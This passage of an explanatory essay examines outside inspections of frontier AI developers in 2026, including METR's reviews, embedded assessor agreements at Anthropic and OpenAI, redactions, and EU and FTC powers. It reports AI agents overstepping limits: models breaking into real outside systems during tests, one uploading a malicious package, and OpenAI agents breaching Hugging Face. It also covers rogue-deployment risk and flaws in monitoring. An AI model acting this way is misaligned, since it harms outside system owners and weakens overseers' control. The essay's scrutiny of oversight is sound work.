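The reviews changed the reports, which suggests that the reviews were not purely ceremonial. An earlier draft of the first review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor. During the second review, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after Anthropic revised its text. Still, Anthropic decided what to revise, and it held a general veto over publication of the second review but did not use this veto.

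### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which companies often summarise for customers or hide from them. Each also shared non-public information about how its staff used AI and how it monitored that use.

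METR looked at whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

Companies would hardly choose that conclusion for an exercise in public relations, and this is some evidence that the inspection was real. They had no right to approve the report, and saw a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But METR itself lists several ways in which the terms fell short of robust accountability:

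- A company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR needed good relations with the companies, and in some cases held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
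- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The silent exit is the most serious of these because it affects which findings reach the public. Suppose ten companies take part and the inspectors find serious problems at four of them. If two of those four withdraw and nobody outside knows they took part, the public sees problems at two of eight companies, or 25%, when the true share is 40%.

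Anthropic's veto in March was less harmful in this respect because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people could have asked why. An inspector who can't promise to publish everything can at least announce every inspection before it starts.

### A public report and a private one

An inspector can measure what a published report leaves out by comparing it with the private version. METR did this with the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. KSL reports that METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees.

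In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. It wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which people who had read only that report could not have known.

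METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the inspectors had found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but readers can't check the redacted parts for themselves. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

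His second reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up progress could increase the risk under review. It also means that deeper access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. In 2025 METR saw fairly little, and Anthropic redacted little. In 2026 METR saw much more, but most of the best evidence stayed secret. The public has to trust METR's judgement, roughly as METR once had to trust Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR has no product to sell and was free to disagree. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are.

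### Evaluators inside the offices

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Difficult negotiations followed. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

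Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators get less access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow topic and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

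OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

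The terms differ considerably, even between assessors at the same company:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts |
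| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Any further access that Transluce requests |
| Veto over findings | None | None, but findings from staff conversations need confirmation | None, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can challenge them publicly | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and Transluce can report a meaningful effect on its conclusions |

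Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its team can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only about released models. The public would therefore learn nothing from Transluce about an internal model, which may be more capable than any released one. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has formal authority over the company, will receive the unredacted findings.

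Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records. If those records were outside the agreed scope, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

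OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that employees help inspectors find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Iraq similarly used to offer inspectors a single spokesperson for each technical area. A company may limit contacts for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, but doing so excludes people whose answers the company did not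 anticipate.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on an outside investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

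Delaying publication is a milder restriction than vetoing it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but a fixed deadline matters, because a company that can always ask for another month has a veto in practice. A delayed report can also reach users too late for them to act on a problem that existed while they were using the model.

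Taking money from a developer can also compromise an inspector's independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but admitted when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring over the summer, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

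### When the developer is mistaken about its own tests

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Closing that gap would not be enough where the company is wrong about its own systems.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told their surroundings were simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued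 their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

In this case, the models treated real systems as part of a test, and so did the people in charge. Auditors usually worry about a different problem, that a model will recognise when it is being tested. Staff who believed the test machines were isolated would have told any inspector so in good faith, and the written test plan would have described the machines the same way. Even the most detailed analysis of the models' weights could not have revealed how the network was configured.

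An inspector with access to the test machines could have found the fault before a test began by trying to open a public web page from one of them, which should have failed. Once a test was running, a record of outgoing connections would have shown traffic to addresses outside the simulation. Reading the transcripts would have been slower, because someone would have had to notice that the models were encountering evidence that the environment was real. The owners of the outside systems might also have had their own logs of the intrusions, which Anthropic did not control. Because engineers can change a network's settings at any time, an inspector would have had to repeat the web page check before every test, or at times the engineers had not chosen.

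An evaluator could run any of these checks without deep knowledge of language models, but would need access to infrastructure, which querying a model doesn't provide. Since nobody was hiding anything, comparing what the staff believed with what the machines were doing would have been enough.

OpenAI had a similar incident in July 2026, when its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated it at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days there but ended up with six.

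The material was far more than three people could read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, described the agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Inspectors in this position depend on software's reports much as the warehouse manager does, but they could measure how much their agents miss by planting known incidents in the material. More time on site would also help, but if AI systems keep producing more text than people can read, inspectors will need reliable tools as well as access.

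### What the law can compel

All of these inspections depended on the companies' consent. Regulators can demand information that a company would prefer not to give, and the company can't end the process by withdrawing.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* The Act lets the Commission request documents, appoint independent experts, and access a model through its interface, source code, or other technical means.

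The Commission can also fine a provider that negligently gives it incorrect information, which gives companies a reason to check before they answer. Anthropic's first reply about its chain-of-thought training turned out to be wrong when METR politely followed up. A company that risked a large fine might have checked its records the first time. But the Act's provisions on these models describe requests and evaluations, not surprise visits to a developer's offices.

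It is also unclear how far the Commission's powers cover a developer's own testing. By mid-October 2026 it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. In the same article, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model on sale but not the laboratory where an unreleased one escaped its test environment. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

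The United States has no equivalent law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). These powers are suited to checking whether a company told customers the truth, but less suited to finding out whether its staff understand a model, because an executive can truthfully testify that a safety team approved a model even if the team didn't understand it.

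States can also go to court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is unproven, but if the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal records that OpenAI's assessors have no right to see.

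Legal powers help only when someone uses them to get the right records. The SEC had ample powers over Madoff but never called the depository. A regulator that demands documents and receives a million pages may also have to rely on the company, or on an AI system, to identify the relevant ones.

### What each kind of access leaves hidden

The inspections differ most in which records the inspectors could reach without the company's help. More technical access is not always better, since some tools that worked on a model's internal activity did worse than plain questions in the auditing exercises. With each kind of access, inspectors could still fail to notice that some part of a developer's oversight was only for show.

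| Kind of access | What an inspector can learn | What hollow oversight could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | The developer's claims and whether its reasoning is consistent | Anything the developer omits or redacts, such as how fast its research is accelerating |
| Queries to the model | How the model answers and acts when the inspector tests it | Different behaviour outside tests, and whether anyone at the company watches for it |
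| Model internals | Raw chains of thought, weights and internal activity | Goals that nobody can yet read from that activity, and warnings that staff ignore |
| Training records | What training rewarded, which tests failed and what staff changed afterwards | Problems that nobody recorded, and records outside the agreed scope |
| Staff interviews | What employees know, doubt or disagree about | Sincere mistakes, such as believing that a test machine is offline, and anything employees are afraid to mention |
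| Unannounced presence | Whether checks take place on an ordinary day and whether the machines are set up as staff believe | Activity elsewhere, faults buried in more material than anyone can read, and whether managers would stop a profitable model |
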